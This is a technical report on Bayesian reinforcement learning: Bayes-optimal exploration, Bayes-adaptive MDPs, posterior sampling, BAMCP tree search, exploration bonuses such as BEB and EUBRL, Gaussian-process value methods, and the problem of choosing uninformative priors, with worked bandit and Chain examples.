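| Policy | Average over the prior | If θ = 0.9 | If θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known θ | 1.303 | 1.800 | 1.100 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1.108 | 1.765 | 0.775 |
| Mean model | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |

The Bayes-optimal policy differs from the optimal policy for the true system, which the agent could follow only if it knew θ. The Bayes-optimal policy cannot earn more expected reward than the optimal policy for any value of θ. The gap is the reward lost by not knowing θ, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that it typically arises early, while the agent is still exploring.

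However, the difference need not disappear. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no limit on the number of pulls, the unknown arm's Gittins index is about 0.70 before the first pull and about 0.50 after one failure. An agent that can get a certain 0.55 per pull elsewhere therefore tries the unknown arm once and, if it fails, never returns to it. When θ is 0.9, the first pull fails one time in ten, and the agent then takes 0.55 for ever although it could have averaged 0.9. The policy is still Bayes-optimal because, under the agent's prior, testing the arm again after a failure would lower the expected discounted reward, even allowing for the chance of such a mistake.

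### Planning as if the doubt were about to end

The mean-model agent takes the sure arm and learns nothing, so it never has a reason to change its plan. More refined versions of this policy have the same defect. Van Hee studied "Bayesian equivalent rules", which start from a formula that finds the best action for a known parameter by scoring each action. The rule averages these scores over the posterior and picks the action with the highest average. With two pulls left, a suitable score for an arm is its expected payment now plus the best payment available next time to someone who knows θ. The second term is the same for both arms because it assumes the agent will know θ by the next pull, whichever arm it chooses now. The scores therefore leave out the value of information, and the sure arm wins on expected immediate payment, 0.55 to 0.50.

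Van Hee proved that such a rule is optimal for the long-run average reward, provided the agent is certain to obtain enough information. For discounted rewards, van Hee knew of no such rule that is optimal in general, but found special cases where one is, including a linear system with quadratic costs and, under some conditions, a simple inventory problem. In both, the unknown distribution produces a new observation at every step regardless of the action. For example, a shopkeeper who sees each day's demand learns about it whatever the size of the order, and has no need to experiment. The mean-model agent in the bandit problem does not have this advantage.

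### Why mixing single-model optima fails

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can fail completely if it instead computes the best policy for each candidate model and combines the results. The paper studies agents that train on a limited set of situations and then act in new ones. In one example, a robot must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time, or read a map that shows the right enclosure. The robot has learned to read the map perfectly in every training zoo, so reading the map is optimal there. In a new zoo, it may misread the map, and looking through the windows is better if that happens more than 5 percent of the time.

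Their proof uses two equally likely MDPs, A and B, with three actions.

| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The optimal policy always takes "switch 1" in A and "switch 2" in B. An agent without memory cannot base its choice on earlier rewards. It loses 0.5 on average with every switch, so its best policy is always to stay. No mixture of the optimal policies for A and B can produce this policy, because neither ever stays.

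The result holds only for memoryless policies. An agent with memory can take "switch 1" once, learn from the reward which MDP it is in, and earn 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth −0.5 + 9 = 8.5, while staying forever is worth 0. The fully Bayes-optimal policy therefore uses actions that are optimal in one of the models. The conclusion extends to agents with memory if staying also turns on a lamp whose colour shows which MDP the agent is in. The best plan is then to stay once and switch correctly from then on, which is worth 9. Staying is the wrong first action in both A and B, because an agent that knew the MDP would switch correctly and earn 1 at once.

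A policy can also be optimal in nearly every model and still do badly on average. In another of their constructions, "switch" gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ε and −*c* otherwise, and "stay" gives 0. If ε is 0.01 and *c* is 200, always switching is optimal in 99 percent of cases but loses 1.01 per step on average. Choosing between the two at random loses half as much.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the value of memory in an experiment. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses the type until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. They trained the agent on 10,000 pictures with a standard algorithm. On new pictures, it often repeated the same wrong guess, because the best policy on the training pictures never needs a second guess. Two variants matched its training performance and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake,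 and the other tried the labels from most to least probable.

The second variant is Bayes-optimal if its label probabilities are right. Suppose there are two possible labels, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Trying the more probable label first and then the other gives 0.2 wrong guesses on average. A policy that always guesses the more probable label never stops guessing wrong when the other label is correct. Randomness partly makes up for a lack of memory. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best memoryless policy draws each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability, here 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

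### Why exact planning fails

The Bayes-adaptive MDP removes the unknown parameter but has a much larger state space. If every state can follow every other, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by the number of states, |S|. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues therefore give |S|^*t* as the number of hyper-states an agent can reach in *t* steps. For the Chain, which has five states, this is about 10 million after ten steps and 95 trillion after twenty, without counting the choice of actions.

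Discounting limits how far ahead an agent must look, but can still leave too many possible state sequences to enumerate. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards beyond the 44th step make up less than one percent of the largest possible return. The Chain has about 6 × 10³⁰ state sequences of length 44.

Strictly speaking, |S|^*t* is the number of histories, and different histories can lead to the same hyper-state. Ten pulls of the unknown arm have 1,024 possible sequences of results but only 11 possible pairs of counts, because the order does not matter. For a fixed number of states and actions, the number of distinct hyper-states grows only as a power of *t*. This growth is still fast when there are many separate counts. The Chain has 50, so the power can be as high as 49.

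Early computations quickly ran into this problem. Van Hee reports that Martin's examples were very time-consuming with only two states and two actions, and that Satia and Lave considered a problem with four states and two actions to be moderate in size. Van Hee aimed to show that much larger problems are manageable if few parameters are unknown. In the Chain, for example, if the designer knows the layout and needs to learn only the probability that an action has its intended effect, there are 21 possible pairs of counts after twenty steps. With five physical states, that makes at most 105 hyper-states, compared with 95 trillion histories.

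Bandit problems are another exception. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, describe optimal learning in general MDPs as intractable but note that Gittins indices make it relatively efficient for bandits. An arm's index depends only on its own counts, so an agent with ten independent arms can compute ten separate indices and pull the arm with the highest, without considering all combinations of counts across arms. In a general MDP, an action also changes the state and therefore which actions are available next, so the problem does not split up this way. Most methods instead approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, often by planning only from the current hyper-state.

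### When the physical state is hidden too

If the agent cannot observe the physical state either, it has to learn how its sensors behave as well as how the system moves. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Bayes-adaptive POMDP for this case. Its hyper-state consists of the physical state *s*, the transition counts φ, and counts ψ of how often each state has produced each observation. The probability of moving to *s′* and observing *o* is the product of two predictive probabilities, one from φ and one from ψ.

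An agent that cannot see its state is also unsure of its own counts. Suppose the robot at the foot of the ramp has transition counts for trying the ramp of 9 for reaching the top, 2 for ending back at the foot and 2 for ending halfway. It recognises the top, but its sensor can confuse the other two places. For each of them, the sensor has a count of 4 for correct readings and 1 for wrong ones. The robot tries the ramp and gets the reading "halfway". It may be halfway (probability 2/13 × 4/5) or back at the foot with a false reading (2/13 × 1/5). Rescaled to sum to 1, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. In the first case, the robot should add one to the transition count for halfway and one to the sensor's correct readings there. In the second, it should add one to the transition count for the foot and one to the sensor's wrong readings there. It has to keep both versions of the counts, weighted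 by these probabilities.

The Bellman equation then applies to distributions over hyper-states. For each action, the agent averages the reward over the hyper-states it still considers possible, and averages the future value over the observations it might receive. The number of hyper-states is infinite because the counts can grow without limit, but Ross and colleagues proved that a finite model can approximate the true values as closely as desired. This model stops adding to the counts once they are so large that further observations change the predictions very little. With counts of 81 successes and 21 failures, for example, one more success raises the predictive probability only from 0.794 to 0.796. The finite model is still very large in practice, so Ross and colleagues also developed a method that plans only from the agent's current belief.

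## What the surveys cover: algorithms for acting under a posterior

Exact planning in the Bayes-adaptive MDP is feasible only for very small problems, so most published methods are approximate. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues sort them first by what the prior describes. Model-based methods place the prior on the unknown transition probabilities, as this report has done so far, while model-free methods place it on the solution itself, such as the value of each state.

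The surveys sort model-based methods by how the agent plans. Offline methods compute a policy in advance for every hyper-state, while online methods plan only from the current one. Some online methods look at most one step ahead, some search a tree of future hyper-states, and some plan on the mean model with an extra reward for unfamiliar actions.

### Two surveys, ten years apart

In 2015, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues judged that applications lagged behind the theory. They found a few successes in advertising and robotics, but most large applications of reinforcement learning were not Bayesian. They gave three reasons: the need for a prior, the difficulty of large problems, and the effort of implementing the algorithms. They thought the need for a prior was less of an obstacle than it looks, because every method for large problems needs some protection against overfitting and a prior provides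 it. They left open how much harm a wrong model does. They also wrote that nobody had solved exploration in large MDPs, with or without Bayesian methods.

Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, cover a wider field. They call the solutions in the 2015 survey impractical for complex tasks, though they rely on that survey for much of their account of the older algorithms. They mainly discuss how reinforcement learning can use seven other Bayesian techniques, including meta-learning and neural networks with uncertain weights. They rate each combination from "poor" to "excellent" on data efficiency, interpretability, generalization and safety. Bayesian meta-learning, for example, is rated "excellent" for data efficiency and generalization.

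These ratings are the judgements of the reviewers, who did not run the methods on common tasks. Their table also gives model-based reinforcement learning the same ratings with and without a Bayesian prior, so it cannot show what the prior adds. Measuring that requires experiments that compare algorithms on the same problem.

### The Chain problem

The usual first test is the Chain, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues take from a 2000 paper by Strens. Its five states form a row, and the agent starts at the left end. The first action moves the agent one state to the right with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends it back to the start. The second action has the two probabilities reversed. Every return to the start gives a reward of 2. A move to the right gives no reward until the agent is in the fifth state, where it stays and receives a reward of 10.

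The best policy is always to take the first action. In the long run, the agent is then in the fifth state 0.8⁴ = 41 percent of the time, and its average reward per step is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.41 × 10 = 3.68

An agent that always takes the second action earns 1.60. At the start, the second action gives an average reward of 1.6 at the next step, while the first gives only 0.4. The agent must accept low rewards for several steps in a row before it can learn how to reach the reward of 10.

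The Chain is too small to distinguish between good algorithms. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that three quite different methods perform about equally well on it. It is more useful for showing how an algorithm behaves.

### Posterior sampling

The simplest of these methods is posterior sampling, which Strens called Bayesian dynamic programming. In bandit problems, it is known as Thompson sampling. The agent repeats four steps:

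1. Draw one complete model from the posterior.
2. Find the optimal policy for that model, as if it were the true one.
3. Follow that policy for an episode or a fixed number of steps.
4. Update the posterior with the observed transitions.

The agent explores because an uncertain posterior produces varied draws. In the earlier choice between a sure payment of 0.55 and an arm that pays 1 with unknown probability θ, the agent pulls the unknown arm when it draws a θ above 0.55. Under a uniform prior, this happens 45 percent of the time. The probability is 20 percent after one failure and 93 percent after 8 successes in 10 pulls.

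In the Chain, the agent has to move right four times in a row, so it matters how long it keeps each draw from the posterior. If it makes a new draw at every step, it might turn back halfway.

Posterior sampling does not calculate the value of an observation, so it wastes pulls over short horizons. With two pulls, its expected total reward is 1.074, compared with 1.108 for the Bayes-optimal policy and 1.100 for an agent that always takes the sure payment. Some of the loss comes from the last pull, when the agent may still choose the unknown arm at random even though it can no longer use what it learns.

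Over long horizons, the randomness helps. Regret is the reward lost compared with always acting optimally for the true system. For a bandit with *K* arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues quote a bound by Russo and Van Roy on the expected regret of posterior sampling after *T* pulls:

E[Regret(*T*)] ≤ √(½ *H* *K* *T*)

Here *H* is the entropy of the prior over which arm is best, measured with natural logarithms. In the example, the unknown arm is best with probability 0.45, so *H* is 0.69. The bound for 1,000 pulls is 26, or 0.026 per pull. If the agent were already 95 percent sure which arm was best, *H* would be 0.20 and the bound would fall to 14. Prior knowledge about which arm is best therefore lowers the bound. The expectation averages over the prior, so the bound does not apply separately to each value of θ.

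For MDPs, the survey reports a similar bound and notes that convergence can be very slow. It still suggests that such algorithms could lead to efficient methods, because the agent needs to solve an ordinary MDP only occasionally.

A method by Dearden and others does value information, but looks only one step ahead. It adds to each action's expected return the average gain from learning that action's exact value. For the unknown arm, this gain is 0.101, the average amount by which θ exceeds 0.55, counting zero when it does not. The arm's score is then 0.601, so the agent tries it. With two pulls, the actual gain is only 0.058, because one pull does not reveal θ exactly. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues therefore describe the added term as an upper bound on the one-step value of exploring. The method can also miss information that becomes useful only after several steps.

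### Tree search with one model per simulation

Looking further ahead requires a search through future hyper-states. A complete search quickly becomes too large, as the previous section showed. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), which instead estimates the value of each action from many simulated futures. Each node of its search tree stands for a possible history *h* of states and actions. A simulation has four steps:

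1. The agent draws one model from its current posterior.
2. It starts from the present situation and simulates a run through the tree. At each node, it picks the action with the highest value of Q(*h*, *a*) + *c*√(log N(*h*) / N(*h*, *a*)), and the drawn model supplies the next state.
3. When the run leaves the tree, the agent adds one node. It continues with a simpler policy until later rewards are negligible.
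4. It adds the run's return to the averages Q of the actions taken in the tree.

N counts how often earlier simulations have visited a node or tried an action there. The second term in step 2 is large for actions that few simulations have tried, so the search keeps checking them even as it concentrates on promising ones. When time runs out, the agent takes the highest-Q action in the real system, updates its posterior and starts a new search.

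The agent's beliefs should change with each imagined observation, and the search gives the models the right weights without applying Bayes' rule within any simulation. Suppose the robot's operator gives θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.2 equal probability, and 1,000 simulations begin with an attempt at the ramp. About 500 use each value, and the attempt fails in about 250 of those with θ = 0.5 and about 400 of those with θ = 0.2. Among the simulations that reach the node "one failure", the two values therefore have shares of about 0.38 and 0.62, which match the posterior that Bayes' rule gave earlier.

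*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the proof, which requires that the choice of action at a node not depend on the drawn model. If each simulated robot could use its own θ to choose actions, it would try the ramp only when θ was 0.5. Every failure would then come from a simulation with θ = 0.5, so in the search a failure would imply that the ramp was the better one.

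According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), this reduces the number of posterior draws needed for *K* simulations of *T* steps each from proportional to *K* times *T* to proportional to *K*, and the agent updates its beliefs once instead of many times. For 10,000 simulations of 44 steps, that is about 10,000 draws instead of 440,000. Guez and colleagues reduce the work further by drawing only the transition probabilities that a simulation uses. This let them plan on an infinite grid, where drawing a complete model is impossible. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), planning time limits BAMCP on that grid, and the number of states has no direct effect.

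Guez and colleagues proved that the estimated values converge to the Bayes-optimal ones, up to a chosen precision, as the number of simulations grows. They confirmed this on bandit problems, where Gittins indices give the exact answer. They also compared BAMCP with other algorithms on four standard problems. The table gives the mean total reward for some of these comparisons. BFS3 is another tree search, and SBOSS draws several models and combines them optimistically. BEB is the bonus method described in the next part.

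| Algorithm | Double-loop | Grid5 | Grid10 | Dearden's Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BEB | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 184.6 |
| Posterior sampling | 377 | – | – | – |

Each of the first four algorithms ran with its best parameter setting within a limit of 0.25 to 1.5 seconds of planning per step. The figure for posterior sampling comes from Strens's paper and has no timing. On the easiest problem, BEB nearly matches BAMCP, and on Grid5 their confidence intervals overlap. The differences are large on Grid10 and in the maze, where BAMCP earns five times as much as BEB.

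These results come from BAMCP's inventors, but *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) also describes its performance as near the state of the art in a range of environments, citing a benchmark study by Castronovo and others. Some of BAMCP's advantage may not come from Bayesian planning itself. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues attribute a good part of its success to the policy its simulations follow beyond the search tree, which the agent learns from real experience by a standard model-free method.

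### Exploration bonuses

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, avoid the search through hyper-states altogether. Their Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB) works as follows:

1. The agent computes the mean model from its counts.
2. It adds a bonus of β/(1 + *n*) to the reward of each state-action pair, where *n* is the pair's total count, including the starting counts of the prior.
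3. It solves the resulting MDP by ordinary methods and takes the best action.
4. It updates the counts and repeats the calculation.

In the bandit example, the unknown arm starts with a count of 2 and a mean of 0.5, so its score is 0.5 + β/3. The agent tries it if β is above 0.15. After a failure, the score is 1/3 + β/4, and the agent tries the arm again only if β is above 0.87. Any β between these values produces the Bayes-optimal plan for two pulls, with an expected total of 1.108. The expected total falls to 1.100 with a smaller β, because the agent never explores, and to 1.000 with a larger one, because it always pulls the unknown arm.

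The bonus can shrink as fast as 1/*n* because new observations change the agent's predictions less and less. Kolter and Ng show that adding one to a count changes the predictive probabilities by at most 2/(1 + *n*) in total. The Bayes-optimal policy can gain from learning only through such changes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bonus with β = 2*H*², where *H* is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, is at least as large as this gain, so BEB never underestimates the Bayes-optimal value.

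That β is far larger than is useful in practice. For two pulls it is 8, which leads to the worst of the three plans above. In Kolter and Ng's experiment on the Chain, *H* was 6, so the theoretical β was 72, but the best value they found was 2.5. With that value, BEB learned faster than a non-Bayesian algorithm whose bonus shrinks as 1/√*n*, also at its best setting. They stress that the Chain is too small for a rigorous evaluation.

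Other methods in the 2015 survey change the form of the bonus. One adds imagined transitions to the counts instead of extra reward, so the agent plans as if its actions were more likely to lead to high-value states. BEB can beat this method on the Chain when β is well tuned, but the method is less sensitive to its own setting. A reward bonus can grow without limit, while this method's optimism is bounded because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

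### Close to Bayes-optimal or close to the true optimum

Kolter and Ng proved that, with high probability, BEB's policy is within ε of the Bayes-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. For a failure probability δ, that number is at most of the order

(|S||A|*H*⁶ / ε²) log(|S||A| / δ)

The bound grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it is far too loose to predict behaviour. For the Chain with *H* = 6, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 250 million steps even without its constant factor, while the experiment lasted 5,000 steps.

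Earlier non-Bayesian algorithms have a similar guarantee, called PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). At all but polynomially many steps, their policy is nearly as good as the optimal policy for the *true* system. Kolter and Ng report that the typical bound for these algorithms is larger than BEB's, growing with |S|² and 1/ε³, but that the bounds are not directly comparable because BEB has to match an agent that does not know the system either.

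The difference between the two standards can be permanent. Kolter and Ng's second theorem covers any algorithm whose bonus is at most β/*n*^*p* for some *p* above 1/2. For every such algorithm, there is a system in which its policy has a probability above 0.15 of staying worse than the true optimum by at least a fixed amount for an unlimited number of steps.

The proof uses two arms. The first pays 1 with probability 3/4, which the agent does not know, and the second has a known payment slightly below 3/4. Suppose the bonus is 1/*n*, where *n* counts the pulls of the first arm, and the known payment is 0.703. After 22 pulls, there is a 0.16 probability that the first arm has paid at most 14 times. Its score is then at most 14/22 + 1/22 = 0.68, so the agent chooses the second arm. It learns nothing more about the first arm, so the score never changes and the agent loses 0.047 per pull forever.

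The threshold is 1/√*n* because errors in an observed frequency shrink at that rate. For the first arm, the standard deviation of the frequency is 0.433/√*n*, so a bonus of 1/√*n* is always 2.3 standard deviations. A bonus of 1/*n* starts at the same size but is only half a standard deviation after 22 pulls. An ordinary run of low rewards can then make a good arm look worse than it is, even with the bonus.

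Kolter and Ng note that Bayes-optimal behaviour fails the PAC-MDP standard. In the previous section's example, an agent with discount factor 0.9 abandons an arm with θ = 0.9 after one failure and never returns, yet this agent meets the first standard perfectly. After that failure, a posterior-sampling agent would draw a θ above 0.55 about one time in five, so it would soon try the arm again.

The table lists the guarantees that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give for several algorithms. BOSS is the method of which SBOSS is a variant.

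| Algorithm | How the agent plans | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | Solves one drawn model | Approaches the true optimum; bounded regret on average over the prior |
| BAMCP | Searches future hyper-states | Approaches the Bayes-optimal policy as simulations increase |
| BEB | Mean model, bonus shrinking as 1/*n* | Near Bayes-optimal at all but polynomially many steps |
| BOSS | Combines several drawn models optimistically | Near the true optimum at all but polynomially many steps |
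| Variance bonus | Mean model, bonus based on posterior standard deviations | Near the true optimum at all but polynomially many steps |

The variance bonus is consistent with the theorem because posterior standard deviations shrink as 1/√*n*. Its guarantee also assumes that the true parameters are drawn from the agent's prior.

The better standard depends on the task. An agent that has few steps left, or that discounts heavily, may be right not to spend steps becoming certain about an arm. Someone who will run a system for years has more reason to want the true optimum. Kolter and Ng add that their theorem describes an extreme case with a fairly small loss, and that BEB showed no serious problem of this kind on the Chain.

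### Priors on values instead of dynamics

A model-free agent does not learn transition probabilities. The 2015 survey's main example of a model-free method is Gaussian process temporal difference learning (GPTD), which Engel and others introduced in 2003. GPTD puts a Gaussian process prior on the value function V, the expected return from each state under a fixed policy. The prior's kernel might encode, for example, the assumption that states in which a car has similar speeds have similar values.

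The agent never observes a value directly, but it does observe rewards. If it moves from *s* to *s′*, the two values and the reward satisfy

R(*s*) = V(*s*) − γV(*s′*) + noise

The noise arises because actual returns differ from their expected values. Each transition supplies one such equation. The equations are linear, so if the noise is normal, the posterior over all values is also normal and has an exact formula. Its mean estimates the value of each state, and its variance measures the uncertainty of that estimate. To improve the policy, a variant called GPSARSA learns values of state-action pairs instead of states. Other methods in this branch apply Bayesian estimation to the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters.

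Ghavamzadeh and colleagues keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate in this model by writing the return from a state as V(*s*) plus a residual with mean zero. If the agent knew the MDP, V would be a fixed number and all the randomness would lie in the residual. If the MDP were deterministic but unknown, the residual would be zero and all the uncertainty would concern V. The epistemic uncertainty is now about V, a consequence of the system's parameters under one policy, rather than about the parameters themselves.

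With a posterior on values, the agent can skip the planning step that makes the Bayes-adaptive MDP so hard, and can work in large or continuous state spaces. However, this posterior does not describe how the system will respond to an action, so the agent cannot use it alone to predict what it would learn from an experiment. The posterior also becomes out of date when the policy or the rewards change. If a new rule made the detour take five minutes instead of three, a robot with a posterior on θ could recalculate its plan at once, while one with a posterior on values would have to relearn the values of the affected policies. Engineers often know something about a mass or a failure rate, but this knowledge is hard to translate into a prior on values.

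GPTD also assumes that the noise, meaning the difference between actual and expected returns, is independent across the states visited in a run. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this clearly incorrect in the usual online setting because the returns overlap. In the common version with constant noise, GPTD is equivalent to treating the return after each visit as a separate measurement.

Treating repeated visits within one delivery as independent measurements can distort the posterior, as the ramp example shows. Suppose the operator's prior for the average time of the always-try policy is normal, with a mean of 3 minutes and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise variance is 2. One delivery then takes four attempts, and the remaining times at the robot's four visits to the foot are 4, 3, 2 and 1 minutes. If these count as independent measurements, the posterior mean is 2.67 minutes, which is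 below the prior mean even though the delivery was slow. Using only the full delivery time of 4 minutes would give 3.33. The distortion averages out over many deliveries, but it can be serious with little data, when a prior matters most.

### Learned posteriors and ensembles

For systems with images or many sensors as input, counts are useless and exact Gaussian processes require too much computation. Without further approximation, the computation GPTD needs to add the *t*-th observation grows with *t*². Much of the newer work therefore uses neural networks to represent the posterior.

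One approach gives every weight of a network a prior, usually normal with mean zero. The exact posterior over the weights is intractable. Zhou and colleagues describe the common alternative, variational inference, which approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. It is fast but tends to underestimate the posterior's variance, so an agent that relies on it may stop exploring too early.

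Some agents with such networks receive a reward bonus equal to the information that a transition provides about the network's weights. Unlike a Bayes-optimal agent, such an agent might keep pulling the arm from the previous section whose θ cannot exceed 0.5.

Ensembles are a simpler approach, in which an agent imitates posterior sampling by picking one network at random and acting as if it were correct. With ten networks, though, the agent has only ten possible models to draw, and they may share a mistake.

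Zhou and colleagues describe meta-learning methods, in which the agent learns how to update its beliefs by training on many related tasks. One network turns the transitions observed so far in a task into a normal distribution over a few numbers that identify the task, and a policy network takes this distribution and the current state as inputs. Together, the two inputs play the role of the hyper-state, with a learned summary in place of the counts. Training aims for the highest average return over the tasks, so its target is the Bayes-optimal policy for the distribution that generated them. For example, a robot trained on thousands of simulated ramps with uniformly distributed θ should learn when to give up on a ramp without calculating a Beta posterior.

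The designer then specifies the prior by choosing the training tasks, which may be easier than writing down a distribution over network weights. This also moves most of the computation to training. According to Zhou and colleagues, methods that use a single network in this way adapt with little data to tasks like those in training, but do poorly on tasks outside that range. Training can even make the agent perform worse on those tasks.

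### EUBRL and the rate of 1/√n

Work on exact posteriors has continued alongside the neural methods. Ma and Lee's EUBRL, for example, plans on the mean model like BEB. The weighted average that it uses in place of the estimated reward is

(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × E

E is the epistemic uncertainty about the state-action pair, multiplied by a scale factor η. P is E divided by its largest possible value, so P is 1 for a completely unfamiliar pair and falls towards 0 with experience.

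In the bandit example, suppose the uncertainty is the posterior standard deviation of θ and η is 3. Before the first pull, P is 1 and the unknown arm's score is 0.87, regardless of its estimated reward. After one failure, P is 0.82, E is 0.71 and the estimated reward is 0.33, so the score is 0.64. Adding E to the estimate would have given 1.04. The agent tries the arm again, but after a second failure the score is 0.47 and the agent takes the sure payment. An η of 3 is therefore small enough that the agent can abandon a good arm. In Ma and Lee's guarantee, η depends on the size of the problem and the required confidence, so it can't be chosen freely as it was here.

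Their guarantees use the true optimum as the standard. In an MDP with *S* states, *A* actions and discount factor γ, the regret after *T* steps is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order

√(*SAT*) / (1 − γ)^1.5 + *S*²*A* / (1 − γ)²

In the worst case, no algorithm can guarantee a first term that grows more slowly. The second term does not grow with *T*, and the first dominates once *T* exceeds *S*³*A*/(1 − γ). For a problem the size of the Chain with γ = 0.9, this threshold is 2,500 steps, ignoring constant factors. Ma and Lee therefore call the algorithm "nearly minimax-optimal".

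They prove a similar result for the number of steps at which the policy is more than ε below the optimum, which is at most of the order

*SA* / (ε²(1 − γ)³) + *S*²*A* / (ε(1 − γ)²)

again up to logarithmic factors. For small ε, this also matches the best possible rate. To their knowledge, no earlier algorithm had achieved this in discounted MDPs without a simulator that returns a sample for any state and action on request.

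Ma and Lee begin by proving these bounds without a prior, using observed frequencies and an uncertainty of 1/√*n*. The bounds extend to Bayesian agents if the prior meets two conditions. First, the epistemic uncertainty must shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, the fastest rate of the form 1/*n*^*p* that Kolter and Ng's theorem does not rule out. Second, the posterior's predictions must either stay close to the observed frequencies or differ from the truth by no more than ordinary sampling error plus a separate bias due to the prior. Priors that meet these conditions can treat state-action pairs as independent or connect them, as hierarchical priors do. The resulting bounds contain terms that depend on the prior, and are nearly minimax-optimal if one constant limits the prior's bias everywhere and the prior's expected rewards are bounded.

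Ma and Lee tested EUBRL on tasks with rare rewards, long horizons and random outcomes. It learned from fewer samples, scaled better to larger problems, and gave more consistent results than the methods they compared it with.

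## Whether a prior distribution can express ignorance

Every Bayesian agent described so far starts from a prior, and guarantees such as Ma and Lee's depend on how biased that prior is. Badings and colleagues' claim about the car raises the more basic problem that engineers who know only the range of its mass may have no justified prior.

### The argument against a prior

Badings and colleagues put their conclusion in one sentence and leave most of the argument unstated. It seems to need three premises:

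1. The engineers know only that the mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg.
2. Any probability distribution over the mass contains more information than this range.
3. Engineers are not justified in building information into a model if they do not have it.

If all three are true, no distribution over the mass is justified, and neither is any probability of the car's behaviour that depends on such a distribution.

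Engineers seldom know only a range, because the range comes from somewhere. If 950 to 1,050 kg is a manufacturer's tolerance, they also know that the manufacturer aims for 1,000 kg, and they can ask what earlier cars weighed. Badings and colleagues accept a probabilistic model when such information exists. If the range is a rough guess, the engineers don't know that 949 kg is impossible, so they assume more than they know even by using the range. The first premise therefore describes a special case, in which the engineers are certain of the limits and know nothing else.

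The second premise is correct. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that a set of candidates can grow without affecting the candidates already in it, whereas probabilities must add up to one. Making one mass more probable therefore makes others less probable. A distribution also fixes the probability that the car weighs less than 1,000 kg, while the range is compatible with any probability from 0 to 100 percent.

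### Indifference and the choice of parameter

The traditional way to add as little as possible is the principle of indifference, which Laplace invoked. It assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. For the car, this suggests a uniform distribution over the mass. But the engineers could just as well apply the principle to 1/mass, which determines the acceleration under a given force. If they are ignorant of the mass, they are also ignorant of 1/mass, yet a distribution uniform over one is not uniform over the other.

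The table shows how much this matters for the original range and a much wider one. The speeds are averages for the earlier case of 2,000 newtons applied for five seconds.

| Uniform over | 950–1,050 kg: chance of under 1,000 kg | Average speed (m/s) | 100–10,000 kg: chance of under 1,000 kg | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 50% | 10.01 | 9% | 4.7 |
| Logarithm of mass | 51.3% | 10.02 | 50% | 21.5 |
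| 1/mass | 52.5% | 10.03 | 91% | 50.5 |

The objection to indifference is sound for both ranges, since nothing the engineers know favours one row over another. But it matters little for the narrow range. There, the choice of parameter changes a decision that depends on whether the car weighs less than 1,000 kg only if the break-even probability lies between 50 and 52.5 percent. Any distribution within the narrow range, uniform or not, gives an average speed between 9.5 and 10.5 metres per second. For the wide range, the choice of parameter can change almost any decision.

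The best action can change even when the range is narrower. Suppose the robot's operator knows only that θ, the probability of success on the ramp, is between 0.2 and 0.6, and must commit to either the ramp or the three-minute detour. For a given θ, the ramp takes 1/θ minutes on average, which is between 1.67 and 5 minutes. A uniform distribution over θ gives a mean time of 2.75 minutes, so the ramp is better, but a uniform distribution over the average time gives a mean of 3.33 minutes, so the detour is better.

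### A thousand possible next states

In an MDP with finitely many states, the prior consists of starting counts. Wang and Polson (2024), in *Pochhammer Priors for Sparse Count Models*, list 1, 1/2 and 1/K as common starting counts for each of K outcomes. They add that people often choose among them ad hoc. Statisticians have recommended each of the three for cases with little or no prior information.

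If an action has 1,000 possible next states and has led to the same one 100 times in a row, the predictive probability of that state is (100 + *c*)/(100 + 1,000*c*), where *c* is the starting count for each state.

| Starting count | Second transition repeats the first | Next transition repeats after 100 identical ones | Identical transitions needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 9% | 98,900 |
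| 1/2 | 0.3% | 17% | 49,450 |
| 1/1,000 | 50% | 99% | 99 |

The starting counts act like earlier observations, and they add up to 1,000, 500 and 1 under the three choices. Under the first two, these imaginary observations outnumber the 100 real ones. The third is not neutral either, because it builds in a strong expectation that a few next states dominate. Before any data, it gives even odds that the second transition will repeat the first.

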